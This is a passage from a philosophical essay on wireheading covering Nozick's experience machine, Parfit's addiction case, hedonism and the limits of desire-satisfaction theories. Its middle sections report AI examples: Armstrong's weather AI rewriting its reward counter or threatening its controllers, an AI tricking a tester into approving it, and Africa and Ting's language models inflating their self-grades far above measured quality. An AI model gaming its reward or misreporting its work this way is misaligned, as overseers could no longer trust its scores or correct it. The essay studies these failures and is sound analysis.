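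Even if Chalmers is right, a simulation can still give people false beliefs about what happens inside it. Suppose Nora keeps careful records of bird migration, but the machine draws a few birds whenever she lifts her binoculars and deletes them when she puts them down. There is no migration, even a simulated one. Or suppose her husband is a crude puppet with no inner life, and the machine adjusts her judgement so that she finds him convincing. Her belief that he loves her is false.

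De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning and fulfilment. This is good evidence that many people don't mind a simulated setting. But Second Life's users know it is virtual and meet other real people there, so their contentment is weak evidence about whether they would enter Nozick's experience machine.

In 1989, Nozick imagined a shared machine, with everyone floating in the same tank and each person receiving a matching part of one illusion. He found this less objectionable than being alone, but still objectionable, because he wanted to share a world with other people and wanted that world to be actual. Others might want only the company. Weijers's survey described a one-person machine whose user would clearly be alone and deceived, and 58 per cent of respondents refused it. We can't tell from their answers how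 many would have refused a virtual town with their friends in it.

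## Whether wireheading is the end of a continuum or a separate failure

The answers to Nozick's question suggest that many people have mixed values and differ in how much weight they give their own feelings. A wirehead could then be seen as an extreme case of this familiar variation. On the opposing view, wireheading is a separate kind of failure, because the wirehead manipulates the measure of success instead of achieving what it is supposed to measure.

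The argument for a continuum goes roughly like this:

1. Everybody gives some weight to their own experience and some to other things.
2. The weight on experience can grow by steps so small that no single step turns one kind of values into another.
3. Someone at the end of this series cares only about experience, and would choose the wire.
4. So a wirehead differs from other people only in degree.

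The small steps alone don't establish the conclusion, just as the row of paint samples doesn't make red and orange the same colour.

The last step also differs from the others because it alone eliminates Nora's preference for true respect over faked respect. Suppose she gives weight *a* to feeling respected and 1 − *a* to being respected. True respect is then worth 1 − *a* more to her than faked respect, a difference that shrinks steadily as *a* rises but reaches zero only when *a* is exactly 1. Whether this makes the last step a difference of kind depends partly on how we define that term, since a preference as small as 0.01 would rarely change what she did.

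### Other things that vary by degrees

People who call wireheading the end of a continuum may also be thinking of how much of the world someone values. A man might care about everyone alive, then only about his town, then his family, and finally just his own mind. But the failed violinist's wish for one pebble on a beach is arguably even narrower, and stimulating the brain with an electrode can't fulfill it.

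Feelings can also keep track of facts more or less closely. The reader of a novel grieves for a woman who never lived. A glass of wine cheers someone up whatever has happened that day. A simulation supplies events for the user's feelings to respond to, and an electrode produces joy in response to no event at all. For Nora, one could measure the closeness of the match by

*T = P(F | R) − P(F | not R)*,

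where *F* is feeling respected and *R* is being respected. If she feels respected 90 per cent of the time when her friends respect her and 20 per cent of the time when they don't, *T* is 0.7. Flattery might raise the second figure to 60 per cent, which would lower *T* to 0.3. An electrode that made her feel respected all the time would bring it to 1 − 1 = 0.

This scale runs smoothly from ordinary life to the electrode, but other conditions can produce the same score as the electrode. If Nora became so depressed that she never felt respected, *T* would be 0 − 0 = 0, but nobody would call her a wirehead. The scale also doesn't account for beliefs. A novel's reader knows that the heroine doesn't exist, whereas the user of Nozick's tank believes that the friends he meets there are real. Finally, the scale describes how Nora's feelings work but not what she wants, and she might hate having an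 electrode in her head.

Tomasik (2014) thinks rewards lie on a continuum, from simple ones that depend on raw input to ones that depend on beliefs about the world. A crayfish that gets shocks in one part of its tank learns from raw input to stay away from that part. The relief an animal feels when it believes it has escaped a predator depends on that belief, and can come even if nothing the animal senses has changed. Tomasik illustrates the continuum with sugar. The nerves that make sugar taste good amount to a very simple model of the world, and a convincing artificial sweetener sets off the same response. Someone who reads "artificial" on the packet has a better model and knows that it isn't sugar.

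Rewards at the simple end are easier to get by accident without their usual causes. Tomasik imagines a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb for ever. The reward of being loved is harder to fake, because it depends partly on believing that the other person loves you, and people can't believe things at will. They can sometimes change their beliefs indirectly, and Tomasik's examples include joining a cult expecting its members to be persuasive and turning to a favourite news source to debunk troubling information.

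His range shows how easily something can set off a reward without its usual cause, but it doesn't show whether the agent has lost anything. A woman who puts sweetener in her coffee knows it isn't sugar, and if she wants the taste without the calories, she has got what she wanted.

The same difficulty affects a friend's suggestion, reported by Tomasik, that society as a whole is drifting towards wireheading through junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control. These satisfy desires that once helped people to survive and reproduce, but without those results. The drift is real if survival and reproduction are the standard. But a couple who use birth control usually want each other and don't want a baby, so nothing has gone wrong by their own standard.

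### Acting on the measure

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defends a version of the opposing view in *Defining AI wireheading*. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. It could rewrite its reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what the wire carries. It could also take over the world's barometers and set them to a high reading, or build a small dome around each one and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading. He doesn't think it would be wireheading if the AI filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because the pressure really would rise, even though the AI would have badly misread what people wanted.

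By his definition, an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure a goal, instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel stops measuring the goal as a result. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere.

The definition excludes many other ways of pursuing a high score on a measure. Schools that teach to the test aim at marks, but usually by drilling facts and skills, which teachers would do anyway. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading either, because hitting targets is a large part of the game. He would be more willing to use the term if an agent found a similar trick in SimCity, where the score is meant to reflect the building and running of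 a whole city.

If Armstrong is right, a wirehead gets none of what he wanted, not even a small or diluted amount. A father who switches on his electrode while his daughter is missing at sea feels the relief of a rescue, but that relief, however strong, isn't even a partial rescue. He may also give his own feelings very little weight, so we couldn't tell from his place on a scale of values that he had wireheaded.

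One of Armstrong's readers asked why we should separate wireheading from other ways of exploiting a reward, since the remedy is always a reward that matches the real goal. But according to Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the remedies differ. If a measure works as intended but captures the goal badly, the designer needs a better measure. If the agent can set the reading itself, a better measure doesn't help, and the designer has to take the reading out of the agent's control. This is a practical reason to treat wireheading as a different kind of failure, and it applies outside AI. A school whose pupils learn only what is on the exam should write a broader exam, but if pupils are altering their marks, the school has to restrict access to the records.

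The remedies are harder to separate for an agent that plans with a model of the world. One reader of *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post that distinguishes several things people call wireheading, would group most of them together because an agent that judges its plans by its current values would reject them all. Another reader replied that this depends on the agent's values, because an agent might highly value typing a command that would make it feel amazingly good.

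### Measures and goals in the eye of the beholder

The contrast between a measure and a goal depends on somebody having the goal. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines an AI that is rewarded when a human tester presses a button to approve its behaviour. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like wireheading. Armstrong then adds that the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and that the developers wanted the button pressed so that he would go away. The software and its behaviour are the same in both versions, but in the second the AI has done what its developers wanted.

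Armstrong concludes that there is no natural category of wireheading, only wireheading relative to a goal. This does not make wireheading a matter of degree. Whether a plant is a weed also depends on what the gardener wants to grow, but once we know the gardener wants lettuce, we can say that a dandelion in the bed is a weed.

Sometimes it is unclear what the goal is. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that taking heroin feels to the addict like getting what they want, and looks like wireheading only to someone who judges the addict's values from outside. Armstrong mostly agreed, but pointed out that addicts want different things at different moments. He described himself as a minor addict of the news, and said he had done things even though he knew before, during and afterwards that he didn't want to do them. In such a case the behaviour fails to serve the person's own wishes, so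 we can recognise the failure without judging their values from outside.

### How small changes in values can change conduct

Armstrong accepts that the boundary of wireheading is unclear. If the domes around the barometers grew until they merged into one dome over the whole planet, an agent pumping air into it would be raising the pressure of the atmosphere. With domes of some intermediate size, it would be unclear whether the agent was wireheading.

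A reader pointed out, correctly, that a small change in what an agent values can cause a sudden change in what it does. He argued that the intermediate domes would therefore never be built, because no reasonably simple set of values would lead an agent to build them. That seems too strong. Suppose an agent gets credit for extra air within *r* metres of a barometer and loses credit for pumping. It will build tiny domes if *r* is 1 and domes the size of towns if *r* is 10,000, and the rule is equally simple in both cases.

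An invented example shows when this happens. A person has one unit of effort to divide between work, *w*, and a wire, *x*, so that *w + x = 1*. A unit of work achieves one unit of good in the world and also brings one unit of pleasant feeling. A unit of effort spent on the wire achieves nothing but brings 20 units of feeling. If feeling has weight *a*, then

*U = (1 − a)w + a(w + 20x) = w + 20ax*.

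A unit of effort is worth 1 at work and 20*a* at the wire, where *a* is the weight the person puts on feeling. She therefore does nothing but work while *a* is below 0.05, and nothing but press the switch once *a* is above it. A very small change in her values, such as a rise in *a* from 0.049 to 0.051, would move all her effort from work to the wire. Any further rise, even to 1, would not change what she does.

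Now suppose that the first hours of anything are worth more than later ones, and that work no longer brings any feeling of its own:

*U = (1 − a)√w + a√(20x)*.

The best split is the one at which a little more effort would add as much on one side as on the other, which gives

*x = 20a² / (20a² + (1 − a)²)*.

The wire's share now rises smoothly, but this version changes two things at once. So in the last column of the table, work brings feeling again, with *U = (1 − a)√w + a√(w + 20x)*.

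| Weight on feeling (*a*) | Wire's share, constant returns | Wire's share, diminishing returns, no feeling from work | Wire's share, diminishing returns, feeling from work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.05 | Any split is equally good | 5% | 0% |
| 0.06 | 100% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 56% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95% | 95% |

In the last column, nobody uses the wire until *a* passes 0.05, the same threshold as with constant returns, but use then increases gradually with *a*. Constant returns caused the jump in behavior, so the jump is not evidence of whether the values differ in degree or in kind.

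The strength of the wire also matters. If it gave only half a unit of feeling for each unit of effort, then with constant returns even someone with *a* at 1 would spend all her time working, because work would give her more pleasant feeling than the wire. A better wire could make her a full-time wirehead without any change in her values. So we can't infer from a person's hard work that she values anything beyond her own experience, or from her taking up the wire that she has stopped valuing other things.

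Behzadan and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, borrowed a model of drug addiction to study when artificial agents wirehead. According to Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the agents played the video game Snake, and the study derived conditions under which a drug-like reward takes over their play. Metoyer's own experiments concern a reward with a fixed ceiling, which might seem safe because it limits how much an agent can gain by cheating.

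His program moves around a grid, where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It gets one reward for finishing and another for relieving three "needs", which are numbers between 0 and 1. The drive *D* is the sum of the squares of the needs. Each need starts at 0.5, so *D* starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The second reward is the amount by which *D* falls at each step. Over a whole attempt, it adds up to the starting drive minus the final drive, which can't be more than 0.75. A button that sets all the needs to zero can't raise that limit, however often the program presses it.

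The best policy is therefore to press the button once or twice and then do the task. On each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, this earned a total reward of at least 1.46, about twice what any attempt could earn without reaching the goal. But the program learned to do the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a simplified grid, pressing was worth as little as 0.012 more than never pressing. In the one setting where he tried it, subtracting 0.1 from the program's reward each time it pressed the button led it to do the task in every run.

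Unlike Olds's rats, which kept pressing the lever, these programs mostly didn't settle on any behavior, and their choices of action stayed close to random. Metoyer treats the result as a failure of learning. Moderate use of the wire, as in the middle rows of the table, would have earned the most reward, but having the wire available ruined nearly everything else the programs did. An observer who inferred a program's goals from its behavior would have wrongly concluded that finishing the task was not one of them.

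Wireheading need not compete with doing the task, since giving oneself full marks takes no effort away from it. Africa and Ting trained two language models to perform short tasks and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, one model's grades for summaries of news stories rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality stayed at about 0.05. The other model also inflated its grades for arithmetic, but still got about three-quarters of the sums right. Some of the inflation had nothing to do with the reward. On summaries, grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. So an act can be clearly wireheading and still occur in varying amounts, alongside varying amounts of honest work.

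### A thermostat, a placebo and a person who wants only to be happy

Suppose someone holds a lit match under a thermostat in a cold room, and the thermostat switches off the heating. Scales of values do little to explain this failure, because the thermostat presumably has no feelings to give weight to. As Hibbard warns, an agent without a reward signal is also not precisely analogous to Olds's rats. The distinction between a measure and a goal explains the failure better, since the match warmed the sensor but left the room cold.

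It is less clear who has wireheaded. In AISafety.info's counter example, an agent is wireheaded no matter who turns the counter up, and holding a match to the thermostat does something similar. Armstrong's definition requires the agent itself to do the manipulating, and the thermostat only responded to the heat. If a caretaker held the match because his employer pays him to keep the reading at 20 degrees, he would be the one wireheading, judged by the employer's goal of a warm room. The boundary between wireheading and heating the room is as blurred as it was for the domes. A candle or a hair dryer near the sensor would warm a little more of the air than the match does, and a large enough heater would warm the room.

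A placebo lets us separate getting a desired experience from corrupting a measure, which the electrode combines. Suppose a sugar pill takes away the pain of a man's broken ankle. If he wants to stop hurting, he has succeeded. If he was using the pain to judge whether he could walk, the pill has made it an unreliable guide, and he may injure himself further. Which description applies depends on his goal, as Armstrong's view predicts, and he may well have both goals at once.

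Now suppose the ankle healed a year ago but still hurts. The pill again changes the pain without changing the ankle, but this time it brings the feeling closer to the facts. So a person can act directly on a feeling without weakening its connection to the world. On Armstrong's definition, the man with the healed ankle hasn't wireheaded, because his pain had already stopped measuring the injury. A continuum based on how well feelings track facts would put his pill near ordinary life, but would put the same pill near the electrode when he takes it for the fresh break.

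The person who values only being happy is the hardest case for anyone who wants a single answer. She is at the far end of the scale of how much weight someone gives to experience, even if she never uses an electrode. If she does use one, she wireheads in the direct-action sense but not in Armstrong's, because the feeling is her goal rather than a measure of something else.

She could still wirehead in his sense by other means. Suppose she keeps a diary in which she scores each day's happiness out of ten, to learn what suits her. After a dull winter she starts writing tens every day because she likes to see the average go up. The diary was a narrow channel for measuring how she felt, and it no longer measures that. Seeing the average rise may please her a little, but she can no longer tell from the diary which days were good.

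## By whose standard wireheading is a failure

If a woman wants only to be happy, an electrode that makes her happy gives her what she wants. Anyone who still calls her life a failure must be using a standard other than hers, and she could reasonably ask why it should apply to her.

In an online debate about wireheading, one participant turned this question into a charge of inconsistency:

1. Nearly everyone in the debate thought there was something wrong with a person who sat wired up, giving himself orgasms for ever.
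2. Nearly everyone in it also denied that there are objective values, which would hold whatever anybody happened to want.
3. Without objective values, caring about the world is no better than caring about one's own percepts.
4. So they couldn't consistently say that the wired-up person had gone wrong.

His opponents answered that the wirehead's life is wrong by their own present values, which many other people share, and that they had never meant more than this. That removes the inconsistency, just as a train can be late by the timetable even though physics doesn't determine when trains should run. But it also makes the verdict weaker than it may have sounded, because a contented wirehead can use his own values to fault his critics for spending most of their lives on things that don't feel very good.

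The lack of objective values doesn't favour wireheading either. In *why no wireheading*, an online discussion, one participant complains that a defender of wireheading treats maximising the brain's reward as the obvious fallback when other goals are unclear. People who decide that nothing matters go on to do all sorts of things. The participant wonders whether the two have different utility functions, since neither can explain to the other why wireheading is or isn't desirable.

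### People who are already wireheads

One opponent of wireheading said that he would not choose it because he would lose almost everything he now cares about. The critic replied that this is an objection only to the path to wireheading, and that he was asking about someone who is already wireheaded and wants nothing else. The opponent answered that the final state is wrong by his own values, so any path that leads there must contain an error.

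This is true only if "error" means a step towards something the speaker dislikes. A man who had an electrode implanted as a baby, and who has never wanted anything but the current, would not have reasoned badly or gone against an earlier wish. We could still think his life was a poor one, but we couldn't say he ended up with it by misjudging what he wanted.

Yudkowsky has proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured together, an idea he calls coherent extrapolated volition. The critic argued that if a simple error can turn somebody into a wirehead, many people have probably already made it, and the AI would have to count their wishes equally with everyone else's.

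An AI can take some people's wish to wirehead into account without imposing it on others. If five people in a hundred want only to stay on the wire and the other ninety-five want to stay off it, all of them can have their way. One opponent observed that a wirehead who wants everybody else to convert is a harder case. This opponent would leave out people whose values conflict badly with his own. The critic asked why, if values are entirely subjective, anyone building an AI to satisfy people's values would include any but his own. A builder might include other people's values because he cares whether they get what they want, but he would still be acting on his own values.

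A commenter on *The scourge of perverse-mindedness*, a post about gloomy reactions to materialism, argues that the problem of wireheading extends well beyond electrodes. He says dogs have been bred to want their masters' approval, and a dog that gets it may be happier than any human. He compares this to the happiness of a Christian who obeys God, and calls the religious outlook a kind of wireheading. He thinks the believer is factually wrong, but that being right matters little by the believer's standard. In his view, if the designers of Yudkowsky's AI put factual correctness above all other values, they have already decided whose values will win.

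The comparison is doubtful, since a believer wants God to exist and would not settle for feeling that God exists. Another commenter suggested checking whether religious children are happier than secular ones. The first replied that anyone who judges by who is happiest is already moving towards wireheading. A third pointed out that the AI is meant to follow the judgement people would reach if they knew more and thought longer, so it should avoid a future of contented dogs if they would then see it as a mistake. His reply works if people would largely agree after reflection. If some would still choose the dog's life, the designers have to decide how much weight to give that choice.

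### Judging a change of values by present values

Hibbard's agent does not rewrite its utility function because it evaluates the result with its present function. People can reason in the same way. A surgeon offers Nora an operation after which she will care only about feeling respected, and an electrode that guarantees the feeling. She would have to live in his clinic, where nobody respects her. At home she has a 70 per cent chance of being respected and a 30 per cent chance of open contempt. At present she assigns 6 points to being respected and 4 to feeling respected.

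| Values used to judge | Staying at home | Having the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's present mixed values | 7 | 4 |
| The qualia-only values she would acquire | 7 | 10 |

Nora can correctly predict that she would give her new life full marks, and still refuse the operation, because she is choosing with the values in the top row. Researchers call this tendency goal preservation, and it isn't absolute. If her chance of true respect at home were only 30 per cent, staying would be worth 3 and she would accept the operation, although she would regret what it did to her values.

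A woman who already has qualia-only values would use the bottom row and accept the wire. For the same reason, she would refuse a pill that made her care what her friends really thought, if caring would make her less happy. So goal preservation explains how someone can consistently turn down the wire, but it gives no reason to think that a person who accepts it has the wrong values.

The rule would protect any values. One reader of the post about materialism imagined that trilobites, extinct sea creatures, had built an AI to carry out their considered wishes, and that armoured trilobites were now combing nutritious mud on planets around every star. Another reader took this to show that extrapolating a species' wishes prevents anything better from arising, since trilobites could never have come to value love. But "better" here means better by human standards, and trilobites would have had no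 reason to want humans to exist.

People are less rigid than this, partly because their present values include a wish to acquire new ones. A man who finds opera dull may take a course in it because he likes having wide interests. He expects his tastes to change and, unlike Nora, approves of the change in advance.

If only present values count, it is unclear what we owe to people who have none yet. A pregnant woman who drinks heavily may frustrate wishes that her child won't form for years. Most people think those future wishes matter. But if future wishes matter, it might seem permissible, or even obligatory, to wirehead people by force, as long as they would be very glad afterwards.

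Some people answer that the two cases differ because the child will exist and have wishes whether or not his mother drinks, while the contented wirehead will exist only if somebody forces the operation on the present person. They add that changing someone's preferences so thoroughly is nearly the same as killing her and replacing her with someone else. That seems exaggerated, because Nora would remember her childhood and recognise her sister. We don't need that claim to object to forcing the operation on her, since she has refused and the surgeon has no right to overrule her.

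Nora's refusal may matter less once the operation is over. Some philosophers have argued that it would be best for certain patients with dementia to die, because of what they wanted before they developed it. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins rejects three versions of this argument, including one that relies on the shape of a life as a whole. If past desires don't settle what is good for those patients, Nora's old wish to stay off the wire may not settle whether disconnecting her would be good for her now.

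### Parfit's addiction case

Wireheading can also mean changing one's desires so that they are easy to satisfy. In "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives an example in which this seems to be a bad plan, even though it looks like an excellent one if a good life is one in which a person's desires are satisfied.

He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you ample supplies, so you never have to wait. The rest of your life goes on as before.

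Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all the desires that a life satisfies, weighted by their strength, and subtracts those that it frustrates:

*value = Σ (strength of satisfied desires) − Σ (strength of frustrated desires)*.

Suppose the craving has a strength of 8 each morning and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3 each day. Over a year, the satisfied cravings add 365 × 8 = 2,920 points and the frustrated wish subtracts 365 × 3 = 1,095, for a net gain of 1,825. A summative theory therefore implies that he has done you a favour, which Parfit finds implausible.

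Parfit argues that we can't ignore a desire just because the person would prefer not to have it. Someone in agony wants the agony to stop and would rather not have that desire. If that desire didn't count, her agony couldn't be bad for her.

He suggests counting only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Before the injection you would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to stop being one. You already considered the morning cravings when you formed these preferences, so the theory doesn't count the cravings again.

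A surgeon could do the same with a wire by giving Nora an hourly craving for a harmless pulse of current, and a battery that never runs out. On a summative theory, this would make her life better if the cravings were strong enough, even if the pulses felt like nothing. It would not make her life better on a global theory if she went on wishing that she had never met the surgeon.

But a thorough surgeon would change that wish as well. Unlike Parfit's addict, who regrets the addiction, a settled wirehead is glad of the wire. Parfit considers a smaller choice of this kind, in which he could stay at home with *King Lear* or go to a party, and would be glad of whichever he chose. He concludes that we should look at his preferences in both alternatives, and that the better evening is the one he would be much gladder to have chosen. If Nora would be mildly glad to have kept her old life but overjoyed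 to have the wire, the same comparison favours the wire. Ranking whole lives counts against wireheading only if the operation leaves her able to prefer the life she lost.

Heathwood accepts a conclusion of this kind in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. In his example, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. The offer includes a pill that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. The new life would satisfy far more of your desires. Heathwood thinks it would be better for you, but he thinks he would turn it down himself, and that doing so isn't irrational. These views are consistent because a person can rationally aim at things other than her own well-being.

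Heathwood points out a problem with trying to avoid the conclusion by judging both lives by the desires you actually have. By that standard, the new life would be worse for you if you declined it but better if you accepted it, because your actual desires would be different. The standard also implies that someone who never wanted to try an unfamiliar cuisine would be better off with her usual dull dinner, even if she would have loved the new food.

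Heathwood doubts that the addiction case works even against summative theories. He finds it hard to imagine that you could strongly want the injection, know you were getting it, still want it while it happened, and feel no pleasure. Parfit's own account of pleasure implies that an experience is pleasant if you want it while you are having it. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, the case resembles a daily craving for coffee or an apple, and Heathwood sees nothing bad in it. He suspects the word "addiction" leads readers to assume some harm.

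His objection depends on a close connection between wanting and pleasure, which he accepts for only one sense of "desire". In another sense, people can want an injection without enjoying it, as they want a vaccination. If a craving can be like that, Parfit's case is possible, and satisfying the craving seems worthless. If it can't, the person in Parfit's case is much more like an ordinary wirehead who enjoys the current, and the case no longer shows that he has gained nothing.

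### Is pleasure good by any standard?

The standards so far judge wireheading by what somebody wants. Parfit also describes objective list theories, on which some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. His examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his bad ones include being deceived. By that standard, a settled wirehead can fail without knowing or caring. But some philosophers who believe in objective value think pleasure is what has it, and their arguments are probably the best case for denying that he fails.

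Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* starts from how much people disagree about morality. In the *Odyssey*, for example, Odysseus's son hangs twelve servant women, partly for sleeping with their mistress's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. When two people disagree about a moral fact, at least one is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. Sinhababu concludes that the usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, and that we should give up any moral belief we can't support in a more reliable way.

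Sinhababu thinks one belief survives, the belief that pleasure is good, because phenomenal introspection (looking inward to see what an experience is like) is generally reliable. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and someone enjoying herself can tell in the same way that her pleasure is good. Sinhababu says that when he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something tasty and is convinced again.

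Rawlette (2008), in *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, makes the more direct claim that goodness and badness are themselves felt qualities. She argues that all positive experiences share a quality we can describe accurately only as goodness, so when we feel it, we know something good.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticizes arguments of this kind in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022). Their defenders compare the goodness of pleasure to the redness of an experience of red, with which we seem to be directly acquainted, with no difference between how it appears and how it is. Carlsmith replies that if the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself, being directly acquainted with the pleasure doesn't acquaint us with its value.

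Rawlette can answer that the felt quality is the goodness. This leaves no gap between them, but makes it less clear what follows for someone who wants other things. The father whose daughter is missing at sea can agree that the relief from his electrode has this quality in full, and still ask why that should make him prefer relief to news of a rescue.

Sinhababu also has to explain why some people look inward and don't conclude that their pleasures are good. He suggests that other feelings interfere, as when guilt about sex makes someone think its pleasure is bad. But he believes that ordinary moral judgements come from emotion, and that pleasant feelings lead people to call things good through an unreliable process. The judgement that pleasure is good might come from the same process. He would need a way to tell an introspective report from an emotional endorsement, and eating something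 tasty would produce both.

Parfit's account of how people arrive at hedonism suggests a further objection, which is that knowledge and pleasure may be worth much more together than apart. On his account, people ask whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good if nobody enjoyed it or wanted it to continue. They answer no, and conclude that all the value lay in the enjoyment. This assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks a real discovery and the joy in it are worth much more together. If so, the wirehead has pleasure without knowledge, and that pleasure might be worth nothing alone.

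Sinhababu argues that we should doubt, rather than deny, that anything besides pleasure is good, so the wirehead may be missing something. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he goes further and concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. Even that conclusion doesn't support qualia-only values, since a stranger's pleasure would be as good as one's own.

### Better designs for bliss

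Other defenders of wireheading think that its bad reputation comes from crude versions of it. The philosopher David Pearce proposes replacing the ordinary range of moods, from misery to joy, with "gradients of bliss", in which people still have better and worse moments but all of them feel good. For example, if moods now run from −10 to 10, a change such as

*new mood = 15 + (old mood) / 2*

would make them run from 10 to 20. Every mood keeps its place in the order. If Nora found out that her friends despised her, she might drop from 19 to 11, and the drop would still tell her that something was wrong.

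One objection is that a drop from wonderful to very pleasant would not make anyone do much about it. Pearce's defenders can point to people who are cheerful nearly all the time and still look after themselves and their friends, though these people feel pain when they touch a stove. It also seems wrong for a father to feel quite good on the day his daughter drowns. Pearce's defenders can reply that he would still want her back and would have done anything to save her. Whether that is enough depends on whether grief has to hurt, or whether all that matters in it is wanting her back and feeling worse than usual.

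Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria comes from stimulants, exercise or expecting something great. Slow euphoria comes from opioids or hugging someone you love, and spiritual euphoria comes from a changed view of the big picture. He thinks wireheading usually goes wrong because people pursue one kind alone. Drugs bring tolerance and withdrawal. Electrodes apparently avoid both, but mice and some people with electrodes neglect food, sleep and their offspring.

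His remedy is to rewire the brain so that each euphoria briefly dulls itself and makes another easier to reach. Two imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, are eager to work in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and blissfully relaxed at night. They never want to stay in one state for long. They go on learning, keep a reasonably accurate picture of their surroundings, and make other people happier.

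This answers the complaint that a wirehead does nothing all day, but nobody has shown that such a brain is possible. Gómez-Emilsson's evidence includes mood reports from hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose from 176 words. Some moods regularly led to others, and "hopeful" and "relieved", for instance, often came between depressed moods and happy ones. This suggests that moods have a structure someone might alter, but it doesn't suggest that altering it would produce a stable cycle of bliss. He expects the research to take billions of dollars and possibly centuries.

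The design also leaves open what Link and Leona value. Gómez-Emilsson wants wireheads to have an accurate picture of the world largely because they will need it to earn a living. If a machine guaranteed their income, they might no longer need that picture, but a person with mixed values would still want to keep it.

### Survival and neglect

Gómez-Emilsson worries that happy people will lose out to what he calls pure replicators, agents that devote everything to surviving and reproducing and don't care how they or anyone else feels. If survival were the standard of success, they would be the most successful agents. He regards a world full of them as a disaster, and few people would disagree. A wirehead whom a reliable machine feeds and cleans for eighty years would also succeed by the standard of survival.

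Most wireheads value survival as a means to more pleasure. A man who gets 100 units of pleasure a day from wireheading but starves after ten days has 1,000 units. If he had wireheaded less, eaten properly and lived for thirty years at 60 units a day, he would have had 657,000. If he wanted as much pleasure as possible, starving was a failure by his own standard, whether or not truth or achievement matters. This objection doesn't apply if someone else keeps him fed.

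Neglecting other people is different, because it can be judged by a standard other than the wirehead's own. A mother who forgets to feed her son while the current is on has harmed him, even if his hunger doesn't matter by her own standard. She would have harmed him just as much by forgetting him over a chess problem, so the fault is her neglect, not her use of the electrode. This criticism doesn't apply to a wirehead who has no dependants, has paid for her own care and has broken no promises.

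## Could an agent that does not value its qualia be conscious?

A wirehead may care about nothing except how he feels. At the opposite extreme is an agent that doesn't value its own qualia at all, and some people doubt that such an agent could be conscious. "Not valuing one's qualia" can mean at least three things:

- The agent gives its experiences no weight as ends. It wants other things, and how it feels makes no difference to how good it considers a world.
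- The agent has no attitude towards its experiences. Even while it is having them, it neither wants them for their own sake nor wants to be rid of them.
- None of the agent's experiences feels good or bad. It may see, hear and think, but nothing is pleasant or unpleasant.

Almost everyone has some experiences that fit all of these descriptions. A driver who sees a grey lorry ahead usually doesn't value the greyness, wish it gone or find it pleasant, but she still sees it. It is harder to say whether all of an agent's experiences could be like this.

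### Giving experience no weight

Under one of her possible sets of values, Nora cares only about whether her friends really respect her. This would not make her unconscious. A utility function ranks worlds, and a world can contain an experience that doesn't affect its ranking. Nora would even have a reason to attend to her experiences, because she learns what her friends think by seeing their faces and hearing their voices.

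This condition is more demanding than it sounds because it also applies to pain. Suppose Nora has a toothache that doesn't affect her friendships, and a dentist offers to cure it for free. If she gives her experiences no weight, she is indifferent between accepting the cure and letting the tooth ache for years. Few people who say they don't care about their own comfort mean that they are indifferent in this way.

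Parfit thought that, in the morally relevant sense of "pain", anyone who feels a pain wants not to feel it. If he was right, Nora has a desire about her own experience for as long as her tooth hurts. She could leave this desire out of her considered goals, as a smoker leaves out his craving when he decides how he would like to live. But if her utility function covered everything she wants, she could give her experiences no weight only if none of them hurt. Even then she could be conscious, since she would still see the dentist's lamp. Whether she could also be in pain depends on what pain and pleasure are.

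### Two theories of pleasure

A hot bath, a joke and a piece of music can all be pleasant, but they don't obviously feel alike. The heterogeneity problem is the question of what makes them all pleasures. Bramble describes two main approaches. On felt-quality theories, an experience is a pleasure just because of how it feels. On attitude-based theories, it is a pleasure because somebody has a favourable attitude towards it, such as liking or wanting it.

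Bramble defends a felt-quality theory in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, on which every pleasant experience contains the same distinctive kind of feeling. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, can find no such feeling common to all his pleasures. He also thinks felt-quality theories don't explain why pleasure and unpleasantness are opposites. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo feel different to hear, but they aren't opposites. The opposition makes sense if a pleasant sensation is one we want and an unpleasant sensation is one we want not to have.

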